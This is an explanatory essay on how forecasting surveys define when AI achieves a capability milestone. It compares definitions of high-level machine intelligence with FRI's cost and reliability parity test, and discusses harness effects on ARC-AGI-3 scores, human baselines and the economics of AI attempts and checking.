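# Defining and forecasting AI capability milestones by human cost and reliability

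## Background: why forecasts need a definition of achievement

A capability milestone is a stated task or level of performance, and forecasters try to predict whether or when artificial intelligence (AI) will achieve it. Some milestones are narrow, such as writing a song that listeners would take for a famous musician's. Others are as broad as doing every job that humans do. Researchers have been asking experts for such forecasts for half a century, usually as a year or a probability. These forecasts mean little without a rule for deciding when AI has reached the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting surveys, requires that some AI system be able to do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

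A hypothetical case shows why forecasts need a definition of achievement. A company gives an AI system a programming job that takes an experienced developer one day. The system succeeds in one out of three attempts. Each attempt costs $900 in computing, and the developer earns $500 a day. One forecaster says AI can do the job because the system has produced working code without human help. Another says it can't, because a finished job costs $2,700 on average and someone still has to work out which attempt succeeded. They agree on the success rate, the cost and the quality of the code, but disagree about what "can do" means. If both had earlier put an 80% chance on AI doing a day's programming by this date, one would now score the forecast as a hit and the other as a miss.

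Forecasters can read a question in opposing ways even when its designers have vetted it at length. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, for this reason, they had to discard a question about how much class time American schoolchildren would spend with AI teaching tools.

A shared definition wouldn't remove all disagreement over AI timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, traces much of the apparent dispute to differing definitions and targets. It also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A shared definition can show which disputes would remain even when everyone is forecasting the same thing.

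### Basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone sets it the task. Adoption is the actual use of that capability, and it can lag by years. For example, a system might write excellent code while a bank's compliance office forbids its programmers to use it. For a question about the general level of AI progress by the end of 2030, Murphy and colleagues told respondents to consider capabilities rather than adoption, noting that regulation, social norms and slow integration could keep AI from doing tasks it is able to do. They asked about adoption in other questions, such as one on the share of American work hours in which people would use generative AI.

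*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) points out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of what the systems will be able to do and how widely they will be used. Someone who expects little economic growth from AI may think the technology will stall, or may think it will advance quickly but see little use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. FrontierMath, for instance, has hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model may finish programming jobs it would otherwise fail if its harness lets it run its own code and read the error messages.

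An expert panel is a group of specialists who answer survey questions, sometimes repeatedly over several years. FRI's panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. It had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when Murphy and colleagues published its early results. FRI also puts many of the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters.

A superforecaster is someone with a documented record of highly accurate forecasts. FRI applies the label to people who finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record comes mostly from geopolitical questions. They are on the panel because they are good at judging probabilities, and they don't need to know much about machine learning.

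### Earlier survey definitions

The early polls defined their milestones loosely. One poll, which the AI researcher Donald Michie described in 1973, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). That phrase doesn't specify which adult is meant or what the computer would have to do.

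Another poll they describe, of 21 people at a 2009 conference, used three more specific milestones. Respondents gave a 50% chance of a machine passing an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test (in which it has to pass for a human in conversation) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The 15-year spread comes entirely from the choice of milestone, since the same group gave all three dates.

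Müller and Bostrom wanted a definition based on behaviour for their 2012–2013 survey, and they avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected some experts to resist it. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They sent the questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 responses. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

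Müller and Bostrom acknowledged problems with their wording. One expert reported being unable to say what a typical human is. They also conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. These sets differ because a few large occupations employ a great many people.

The definition does not mention cost, so a machine that practised law competently for a million dollars a day would qualify. It only implies a standard of reliability. Someone who finishes one day's work in three is hardly practising a profession "at least as well" as a typical human, so most readers would probably conclude that the system in the programming case does not qualify, although the definition does not require them to.

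The surveys that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 added cost to the definition of HLMI. They kept the name but changed nearly everything else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Its definition requires that unaided machines be able to accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses the same words.

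This bar is much higher than Müller and Bostrom's. It covers "every task" rather than "most professions", and the machine must be both better and cheaper than the human, not just equally good. Respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Reliability is still missing as a separate condition. "Better" could be read to include it, but that leaves unclear how to rank a machine that usually beats the professional but occasionally fails in a way no professional would. Such failures hardly matter in translating restaurant menus, but in surgery they could determine whether the machine counts as better.

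Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two milestones should fall close together, and the researchers could not confidently explain the 69-year gap.

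Later accounts of this result have also confused capability with adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have made the same mistake.

The same survey also used a third, far more lenient standard. Respondents estimated when 39 narrower tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch, would become "feasible". A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, if it chose to. The system does not have to exist, and the general definition sets no limit on cost or failures. The programming job from the start of this section would therefore count as feasible perhaps a year before a machine first did it.

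Other researchers have varied the scope of the milestone. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks AI could feasibly automate. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. A share can show partial progress, whereas HLMI as AI Impacts defines it is not achieved until AI meets the standard on every task. But measuring a share requires a way of counting tasks, and people can divide the same job into ten tasks or a hundred.

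*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that recontacted some of AI Impacts' earlier respondents. It uses a milestone that is reached when machines can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. "Collectively" means that no single system has to perform every task, and "almost all" allows for a few exceptions.

The abbreviation HLMI has stayed the same through all these changes. In *Forecasting AI Progress* it even stands for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence. So HLMI dates from different surveys may be forecasts of quite different events.

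AI Impacts' wording also remains in use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, with "every task better and more cheaply" as the definition. The article adds that this "seemingly" includes robotics, which leaves a major requirement uncertain. If it does, machines must be able to do the work of plumbers and electricians as well as programmers to reach the milestone.

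### FRI's parity test

In the summer of 2025, FRI set out its own rule for when a capability counts as achieved. The rule accompanied a question in LEAP's first wave, or survey round, about the general level of AI progress at the end of 2030. An AI system must exist that can do the task under two conditions, which Murphy and colleagues label "Inexpensively" and "Reliably".

- Cost parity: the system works "with a computational cost not exceeding the salary of an appropriate 2025 human professional" who spends the same amount of time attempting the task.
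- Reliability parity: the meaning depends on context, but typically the system must do the task "as reliably as, or more reliably than" people who did it professionally in 2025.

Under this rule, the two forecasters in the programming case have much less to argue about. The system fails on cost because each try costs $900, compared with $500 in salary for a developer. It also fails on reliability, unless professional developers abandon two out of three such jobs. If the price of a try fell to $50, the system would meet the cost condition, and the forecasters could focus on its reliability.

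The table sets the rule beside the earlier ones.

| Definition | What AI must do | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, survey of 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; partly implied by "as well as" |
| HLMI, surveys of 2022 and 2023 | Every task, better than human workers | Lower than human workers' | Not mentioned; partly implied by "better" |
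| Full automation of labor, 2023 | Every occupation, better than human workers | Lower than human workers' | Not mentioned; partly implied by "better" |
| "Feasible" task, 2023 | One named task, which a leading laboratory could build a system to do within a year | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FRI's parity test, 2025 | One named task, which an existing system can do | No higher than a 2025 professional's salary | At least equal to 2025 professionals' |

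FRI's rule is easier to satisfy than the AI Impacts definitions in one respect, because the AI only has to match the human. It is stricter than the "feasible" standard, because somebody must have built the system. It also fixes the human baseline at 2025. Otherwise, the standard would change as professionals became faster with AI's help or as their pay changed.

The two conditions do not cover the quality of the work, so each task description must specify it. For example, FRI describes a three-minute song that listeners would judge, without knowing its origin, to be as good as a major label's release. If a task description is vague, applying the parity test carefully will not make it precise.

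The tasks are part of three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant; moderate progress, in which it is an effective collaborator; and rapid progress, in which it can compete with and surpass the best human minds and workers. Five indicators define the scenarios: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (carrying out projects on someone's behalf) and robotics. FRI intends to resolve the question by asking the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 which scenario best matches AI's capabilities at that time. The parity test is meant to give those judges and today's forecasters the same definition of "can".

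Karger and colleagues used the scenarios again in a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for the probability of each scenario and for forecasts of economic growth, employment and inequality under different scenarios. This design depends on the definition of achievement. If one economist took "rapid progress" to mean impressive but unaffordable demonstrations, and another took it to mean machines cheaper than staff, their growth forecasts for that scenario would not be comparable. The paper summarises the definition as doing things "as inexpensively and as reliably as humans today", which omits the word "professional" and the fixed year.

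The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the LEAP panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, which returned to the rapid scenario and asked when it would arrive. Forecasts in several surveys now depend on this one short definition, in which the two parties being compared are described only as "an AI system" and an "appropriate" human professional.

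## Which AI system and which human are compared

Under FRI's rule, a capability counts as achieved once "there exists an AI system that can do it" at a professional's cost and reliability. Forecasters who accept this wording can still disagree about whether a lab's unreleased model counts, or whether the professional is an average one or the best in the field.

### One system or several

The rule applies to each task separately. If one model writes good songs and another books good holidays, AI has achieved both capabilities, even if no system can do both. But for each task, the same system has to meet both the cost and reliability conditions. AI does not pass the parity test with one cheap system that often fails and another that is dependable but costs ten times a human's salary.

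Some of the scenario texts require more versatility than the rule does. In the rapid scenario, Murphy and colleagues describe "a single AI agent" that writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, adapts it into a film, and negotiates the contracts and launches the marketing campaigns for both. Four specialised systems that each did one of these jobs would not fit this description, although the agent's "sibling agents" may run the publishing company and the film studio.

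Karger and colleagues were more explicit in a separate question about household robots. The robot must be commercially available and do at least four of five chores as well as the median human, succeeding in more than 99% of attempts. The chores are handling the dishwasher, doing laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. They told respondents in a note that the same robot has to do them. If shops sold five excellent machines, one for each chore, the answer would still be no.

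### Models and their harnesses

FRI writes "system" rather than "model", which suggests that the harness counts too. Harnesses can change results a great deal. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, gave the model scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test with different harnesses.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, which depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, the scorers divide a human baseline number of actions by the AI's number and square the result, so an AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels earn nothing.

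A system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by working more efficiently but getting stuck on some of the later levels. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and works the same way for every developer's models. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own model to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost at three settings for how much the model reasons.

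| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It was also cheaper with the adapter at every setting.

In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared scores from different harnesses. It had set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

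The higher score matters for deciding whether a capability exists, because FRI's rule requires only one system that can do the task, and Astra with the adapter is a system. The lower score is more useful for comparing developers, because every model gets the same support.

That argument doesn't apply to every harness. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it excluded harnesses from its official scores on the grounds that a harness can contain its designers' solutions. Researchers had built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation also published a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human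 moves.

Replaying a person's moves doesn't show that an AI has a capability. A harness with a handwritten strategy is a less obvious case, and should be judged by whether it works on jobs its designers haven't seen. If a company builds a harness for small web-development jobs, and it handles new customers' requests as well as a freelancer would, the company has an AI system that can do those jobs. FRI's rule doesn't require the same harness to help with anything else. ARC Prize has reason to be stricter because it is trying to measure general intelligence.

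Tools can also make the comparison unequal. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and handle moving patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In a professional job, both the human and the AI would normally have their usual tools.

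### Human help

FRI's rule does not specify how much human help a system may have, and the amount varies between scenarios. Household robots need "occasional human guidance" in the slow scenario but must work without any in the moderate one. In the moderate scenario, laboratory systems work with human research assistants, and novels get "typical levels of editing by a human publisher". Novels in the slow scenario need heavy rewriting.

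The most natural reading is that an AI may have whatever help a human professional would get. Novelists have editors and senior scientists have assistants, but someone loading a dishwasher doesn't usually need a supervisor. Under this reading, an AI novelist would still qualify after a publisher's ordinary edit, but not if a ghostwriter repaired the plot.

### Unreleased and restricted systems

"There exists" also covers systems that the public cannot use. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, though the model itself appears to be very good at such work. The software developer Simon Willison reports that it scored 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

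These scores don't establish parity with security professionals, because that would require professionals' results on comparable work. But suppose that Astra without its restrictions could do a security tester's job as cheaply and reliably as a person. Someone using the public version, which would refuse every time, might conclude that it fails on reliability. Under FRI's wording, the capability would still exist, because the unrestricted system could do the job and the refusals reflect a decision about who may use it and for what.

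If every existing copy of the system refused to do the job, and removing the refusals took months of further training, no system could yet do the job, although a laboratory could build one that could. This would meet AI Impacts' "feasible" standard but arguably not FRI's.

Unreleased models are also hard to assess. The panel that judges the scenarios in December 2030 may not know a model exists, or may have to rely on a developer's claims or reports from a few outside testers. The robot question avoids this by specifying a "commercially available" machine, which is easier to check. But a company could then delay the milestone by a year if it held back a finished product.

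### Capability without adoption

FRI's scenarios leave out adoption. If they included it, a forecaster who expected strict regulation and one who expected weak AI could choose the same scenario. Karger and colleagues needed to separate these two expectations to learn how much disagreement about the economy comes from disagreement about AI's abilities.

This exclusion is harder to apply to customer service, because the customer takes part in the task. In the moderate scenario, a company could probably replace nearly all its human agents, "provided customers are not opposed in principle to AI customer service". This condition excludes customers who would reject any machine, however good, but it doesn't clearly exclude those who ask for a human because the last chatbot wasted their time.

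In a hypothetical example, 100 callers have a complaint. Twenty object to AI on principle, ten refuse it because of bad experiences, and the AI resolves 63 of the other 70 complaints. Human agents would resolve 85% of complaints in each of these three groups.

- Counting every caller, the AI resolves 63%.
- Leaving out those who object on principle, it resolves 79%.
- Leaving out everyone who refuses to deal with it, it resolves 90%.

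The AI beats the human agents only on the third count. FRI's proviso points to the second, on which the AI falls short. The third is also defensible, since the ten callers were reacting to an older product and the new system had no chance to help them. But it seems too generous to treat all reluctance as a problem of adoption, because winning over a suspicious customer is part of a human agent's job.

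### Which people set the standard

The general rule refers to an "appropriate" professional, but the scenario texts compare AI with many different people.

| Scenario | Task | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Literature reviews | A "capable PhD student" |
| Slow | Well-defined errands that take an hour or less | A "competent human assistant" |
| Moderate | Making coffee and handling the dishwasher in any US home | "Most humans" |
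| Rapid | Freelance software engineering | Every human freelancer, including the best |
| Rapid | Managing a publishing company and a film studio | "Highly competent CEOs" |

The choice of human can move a milestone by years. An AI that does better work than 600 of 1,000 freelance engineers has overtaken most of them, but the other 400 still outperform it, and the rapid scenario requires that none do. A standard that requires beating everyone also depends on how many people are compared, because the best of a million engineers is probably better than the best of a thousand.

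It isn't clear how literally to take "no human". One engineer might be unbeatable in an obscure programming language and ordinary at everything else. If the AI has to beat every such specialist at their specialty, it may not reach the milestone for a very long time, but it could do so much sooner if it only has to be better across a typical mix of jobs.

The references don't always fit the general rule either. Most people who load dishwashers aren't paid for it, and a hotel's kitchen staff would be faster than "most humans". FRI's reliability condition allows for such exceptions because the comparison is only "typically" with professionals. For a literature review, the text sets the quality at a PhD student's level but doesn't specify whether the "appropriate" salary is the student's or a professor's, which would allow a larger computing budget.

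Even a single set of human results can yield several standards. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation estimated the fewest actions that someone who already understood a game would need. It also combined the best first attempts at each level into one playthrough, which perhaps no single person achieved. For the official baseline, it ranks the people who completed a level by number of actions and uses the middle result, or the one just below the middle when the number of people is even. An AI could pass the official baseline and remain well short of the other two standards.

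### The professional of 2025

FRI's choice of 2025 for the human baseline can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a job took a developer eight hours in 2025 and takes the same developer two hours in 2030 with AI's help. An AI working alone that matches the developer's 2025 performance passes against a 2025 baseline but may fail against a 2030 one.

The later test would be much harder to pass. A professional with AI can accept the AI's work when it is good and correct it when it isn't. The AI alone can match that only once the person's corrections add almost nothing. This comparison would matter to an employer in 2030, who would be choosing between the AI alone and a person who uses it. FRI's fixed date makes the forecast clearer but less informative about whether the person would keep the job.

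Even the 2025 professional may have had help from AI. Karger and colleagues cite a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 78.5% of developers said they used AI in their work that year. FRI doesn't specify whether its 2025 professional uses these tools.

The economics survey by Karger and colleagues also leaves the date out of the reliability condition. The LEAP version compares reliability with people who do the tasks "professionally in 2025", but the survey's wording ends at "professionally". The survey's cost condition still refers to a 2025 professional, so a respondent could compare the AI's cost with that of professionals in 2025 and its reliability with that of professionals in 2030.

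The two surveys use slightly different tests. Suppose professionals completed 95 of every 100 jobs correctly in 2025, and AI tools raise this to 99 by 2030. A system that completes 97 correctly in 2030 passes the LEAP version, but it fails the economics survey's version if the reader takes "professionally" to mean the standard at the time of judging. Few respondents probably noticed the difference, and the scenario texts mention 2025 often enough to suggest that year's standard applies throughout.

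### Measuring a human baseline

The comparison also requires measuring what the chosen people can do. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more thorough attempts. Its benchmark consists of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Only two people had tried the hidden puzzles in the original ARC-AGI, and they scored 97% and 98%.

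This time the researchers tested 407 members of the public in person. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle in the final set, and at least two of them solved it.

Individual attempts often failed, so this last result is not a human score of 100%. Across everything the researchers tested, including material they later dropped, participants solved 62% of the grids they attempted. For the puzzles that were selected, Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 66% across all attempts and 75% when they aggregate the results by puzzle. An AI that scored 70% would be above the human level by the first two figures and below it by the third.

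ARC-AGI-3 has a similar selection rule. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. A game that three in ten members of the public can finish has about an 85% chance of being kept. The claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore describes people as a group, and a typical person who tried every game would score lower.

The baseline for actions also excludes people who failed to complete the level. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. That is more impressive than beating a baseline that included everyone who tried.

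Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 tests had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. The $5 bonus for each solved game gave them a reason to abandon hard games for easier ones. The foundation excluded sessions in which participants rushed through the games with little effort. Excluding them makes sense for measuring what people can do, but a standard based on how reliably professionals work would have to include their careless work.

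Who is recruited matters more for professional work than for puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance on their puzzles and occupation, programming skill or any other background they asked about, so members of the public were a reasonable choice. They would be useless as a baseline for surgery or tax law. Qualified people cost more to hire, which makes it tempting to test only a few.

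*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should report about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

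FRI's rule does not require such a measurement, so the panel in 2030 will have to rely on whatever baselines researchers have published by then and on its members' judgment of what a competent professional could do in 2025.

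## What it means to match human cost

FRI compares an AI system's computing cost with the salary of a professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Karger and colleagues used the same words in their survey of economists. The "same amount of time" can mean the hours the professional needs or the hours the AI needs, and whether a system passes can depend on which is used.

### Totals and hourly rates

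Suppose a professional who earns $60 an hour needs eight hours for a job, so the job costs $480 in salary. An AI system does the same job in half an hour with $100 of computing.

The system passes if the phrase refers to the professional's eight hours, because the AI costs $100 for the task and the professional costs $480. It fails if the phrase refers to the AI's half-hour, because the professional would earn only $30 in that time. This second reading amounts to comparing hourly rates, which are $200 for the AI and $60 for the professional.

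Comparing hourly rates is arguably closer to the wording, but it gives strange results. The same AI would pass if its operator spread the $100 of computing over two hours, because the rate would drop to $50 an hour, even though the customer would wait longer and save nothing. A system that took 40 hours and cost $600 would also pass, at $15 an hour, although the professional would have done the job for $480.

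FRI probably meant total costs. The scenario texts mention speed separately where it matters. For example, robots in the moderate scenario must handle a dishwasher "as fast and reliably as most humans". But respondents had only the phrase itself to guide them. AI systems often work much faster than people, so a forecaster who compared hourly rates would usually have applied a stricter test.

FRI's cost condition applies to each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If an AI also meets the reliability condition, so that its attempts cost no more than a professional's and succeed at least as often, then its cost per successful job (cost per attempt divided by success rate) is no higher than the professional's. If a system meets only the cost condition, its cost per successful job could be higher. For example, if its attempts cost $400 each and one in four succeeds, each success costs $1,600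 on average.

### Which salary and which computing cost

FRI doesn't specify where the "appropriate" professional lives. Suppose an AI run costs $30 and replaces two hours of work. It passes the cost test against a professional who earns $60 an hour, but fails against an equally skilled one who earns $10 an hour in another country. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) addresses this by assessing each task separately in each country. It counts a task as exposed to automation only if current technology can do or reorganise a substantial part of it "at sufficient quality, reliability, and effective cost".

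Some tasks, such as ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, are nobody's job, so there is no salary to compare with an AI's cost. The closest thing to a human cost for these puzzles is what Chollet and colleagues paid their participants. Someone who received $130 for the session and $5 for each of ten solved puzzles would have cost $18 a puzzle, and someone who solved two would have cost $70. One more solution would have added only $5 to the payment. An AI that solved puzzles for $10 each would be cheaper than either participant's average but more expensive than paying a participant for one more solution.

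"Computational cost" is also ambiguous. It could mean what the user pays or what the provider spends on chips and electricity. If a developer sells its service at a loss to win customers, its system could match human cost by the first measure but not the second. Outsiders can usually see only list prices, which may differ from what large customers pay. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) notes that discounts can push the real price below the list price and that most contracts with companies are private.

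### Costs the test leaves out

Comparing computing with salary leaves out several other costs:

- Someone may have to check the work, for example by reading a contract or testing code.
- If an attempt fails, someone has to pay for another one or do the job by hand.
- A company has to connect the system to its files and procedures, and teach its staff to use it.
- The developer pays to train the model before it does any jobs.
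- A robot needs a body. If its software costs a few cents a day to run, it could pass on computing cost even if the machine cost more than the house it cleans.
- An employer pays more than salary, including payroll taxes, insurance and office space. If these add 30%, the $480 job really costs $624.

The last item makes the human look cheaper than they are, while the others flatter the AI.

One-off costs matter less the more often a company uses the system. If adapting it costs $50,000, that adds $500 to the cost of each job over 100 jobs, but only $5 over 10,000. So software that saves money for a hospital chain could lose money for a village clinic.

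Work is usually called "exposed" to AI if the technology could do or change it, even if automating it would not be cost-effective. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which tasks are cost-effective to automate with computer vision.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how researchers can estimate such costs. It covers more than 420 tasks from O\*NET, a database of American occupations. For each task, it estimates how many visual judgments are required and how many categories each judgment has to distinguish. Classifying animals for a zoologist might take a single judgment with 500 possible species, while another task requires 20 judgments. More complex tasks need more expensive models.

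The study also estimates what share of their time the worker spends looking at things, because a vision system can't replace the rest. ChatGPT produced the initial estimates of all these quantities, so they are rough.

FRI reasonably leaves out integration, which is mostly a matter of adoption. Excluding checking is harder to justify. If a lawyer has to spend three hours verifying an AI's research memo that would have taken her four hours to write, the AI has done much less than four hours of her work.

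### The cost of a usable result

An employer who wants finished work has to count these other costs. Suppose she gives every job to an AI first, has someone check the result, and passes the job to a human if the AI has failed. Her average cost depends on four quantities:

- c is the computing cost of one attempt.
- v is the cost of checking it.
- p is the probability that it succeeds.
- H is the cost of having a human do the job.

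She always pays c and v. She also pays H whenever the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. Her average cost is therefore:

c + v + (1 − p)H

Using only humans costs H. Trying the AI first is cheaper if c + v + (1 − p)H is less than H, which simplifies to:

p > (c + v)/H

Suppose an AI attempt costs $40, checking it costs $90, and the same job costs $480 in human labour. If the AI succeeds half the time and a human does the job when it fails, the average cost is $40 + $90 + 0.5 × $480 = $370, which saves $110 a job. The break-even success rate is $130/$480, or about 27%.

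So this employer would save money with an AI that fails FRI's test, assuming professionals succeed at more than half of such jobs. An AI can also pass the test and still cost her more than a professional. Suppose each attempt costs $400 and succeeds 95% of the time, and professionals do no better. The AI meets both of FRI's conditions. But if the employer has to pay $90 to check its work and wouldn't check a professional's, the average cost is $400 + $90 + 0.05 × $480 = $514, which is more than the $480 she would pay the professional.

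In the $370 example, cheaper computing would save little. Even if attempts were free, the average cost would fall only to $330, because the employer would still pay for checks and for human labour on half the jobs. Raising the success rate to 75% would lower the average cost to $250.

The formula assumes that checks catch every failure and that the human always succeeds. It also assumes that the human starts from scratch, which may be too pessimistic about AI, because a programmer who inherits a nearly working program could finish it in an hour.

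### Repeated and unnoticed failures

The employer could let the AI try again before calling in a human. Whether this helps depends on why the AI failed. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, a second try will complete half of the failed jobs. If the AI can always do half of the jobs and never do the other half, its success rate on first attempts is still 50%, but retrying is useless.

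The table gives the average cost per job in each case, with a check after every attempt and a human taking over if the last attempt fails.

| Maximum number of AI attempts | Each attempt has a separate 50% chance | The same jobs always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $370 | $370 |
| 2 | $315 | $435 |
| 3 | $287.50 | $500 |

When the same jobs always fail, allowing three attempts costs more than using a human from the start. Most systems probably fall between these extremes. Another attempt is worth making only if its chance of success after the earlier failures is above 27%. That chance can't be calculated from the success rate on first attempts, which many benchmarks report.

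Undetected failures can cost much more. Suppose the check misses one failure in five, and each missed failure eventually costs $3,000 to fix. With one attempt per job and a 50% success rate, 10% of jobs go out with a hidden fault, which adds $300 to the average cost. Humans redo another 40% of jobs, which adds $192. The attempt and the check cost $130, so the total is $622 a job. If humans made no such mistakes, the AI would save money only if a missed failure cost less than $1,580.

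This makes it hard to assign one cost to "writing code" or "drafting contracts". An employer could skip checking a program that sorts holiday photographs, because a hidden fault might cost nothing to fix, but the same fault in a payroll system could be very expensive.

### What an attempt costs

The computing cost of attempting the same task varies enormously. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. They charge more for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads.

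*The Harness Effect* (2026) explains why long jobs become expensive for AI agents, which work in turns. At each turn, the harness sends the model the history of the job so far, along with instructions, tool descriptions and any retrieved documents. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads a total of 110,000 tokens of history over ten turns and 420,000 over twenty, so doubling the number of turns almost quadruples the reading. Retries and dead ends add more turns.

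Providers reduce this cost by charging less, often about a tenth of the normal price, for text the model has recently read. *The Harness Effect* attributes nearly the whole bill to input, because agents may read about 100 tokens for each one they write.

That isn't true of every agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that when agents used little reasoning effort, output made up 3.6% of tokens but 53.6% of spending at list prices for the model Kimi K3. Repeated input made up 89.9% of tokens but 26.8% of spending, because it is billed at a discount. These shares imply that the same work would have cost more than three times as much without that discount. A system could therefore pass or fail FRI's cost condition because of how its harness stores a conversation.

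Spending more can also make an attempt more likely to succeed. The agents nearly always succeeded on four of the study's five coding tasks. The exception was a fault in astropy, a software library for astronomers. Agents given only the original description of the problem fixed it 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at high effort. At a human cost of $480, this improvement would be worth up to about $250 more per attempt.

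Better instructions also helped. The success rate was 99.6% across ten better-structured descriptions of the same fault. But someone has to write those descriptions, and the computing bill doesn't include their time.

The choice of model affects cost even more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) calculated costs for agents that work with data, using list prices from 6 October 2026. A basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, about 150 times less. The GLM figure is an upper limit because the researchers couldn't see whether GLM received discounts for repeated text. GLM would be the better bargain only if it did the tasks equally well.

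*OWE-Bench* (2026) compares scores and costs on long engineering tasks:

| Model | Average score | Model cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | $234.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | $52.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0% | $38.65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1% | $87.70 |

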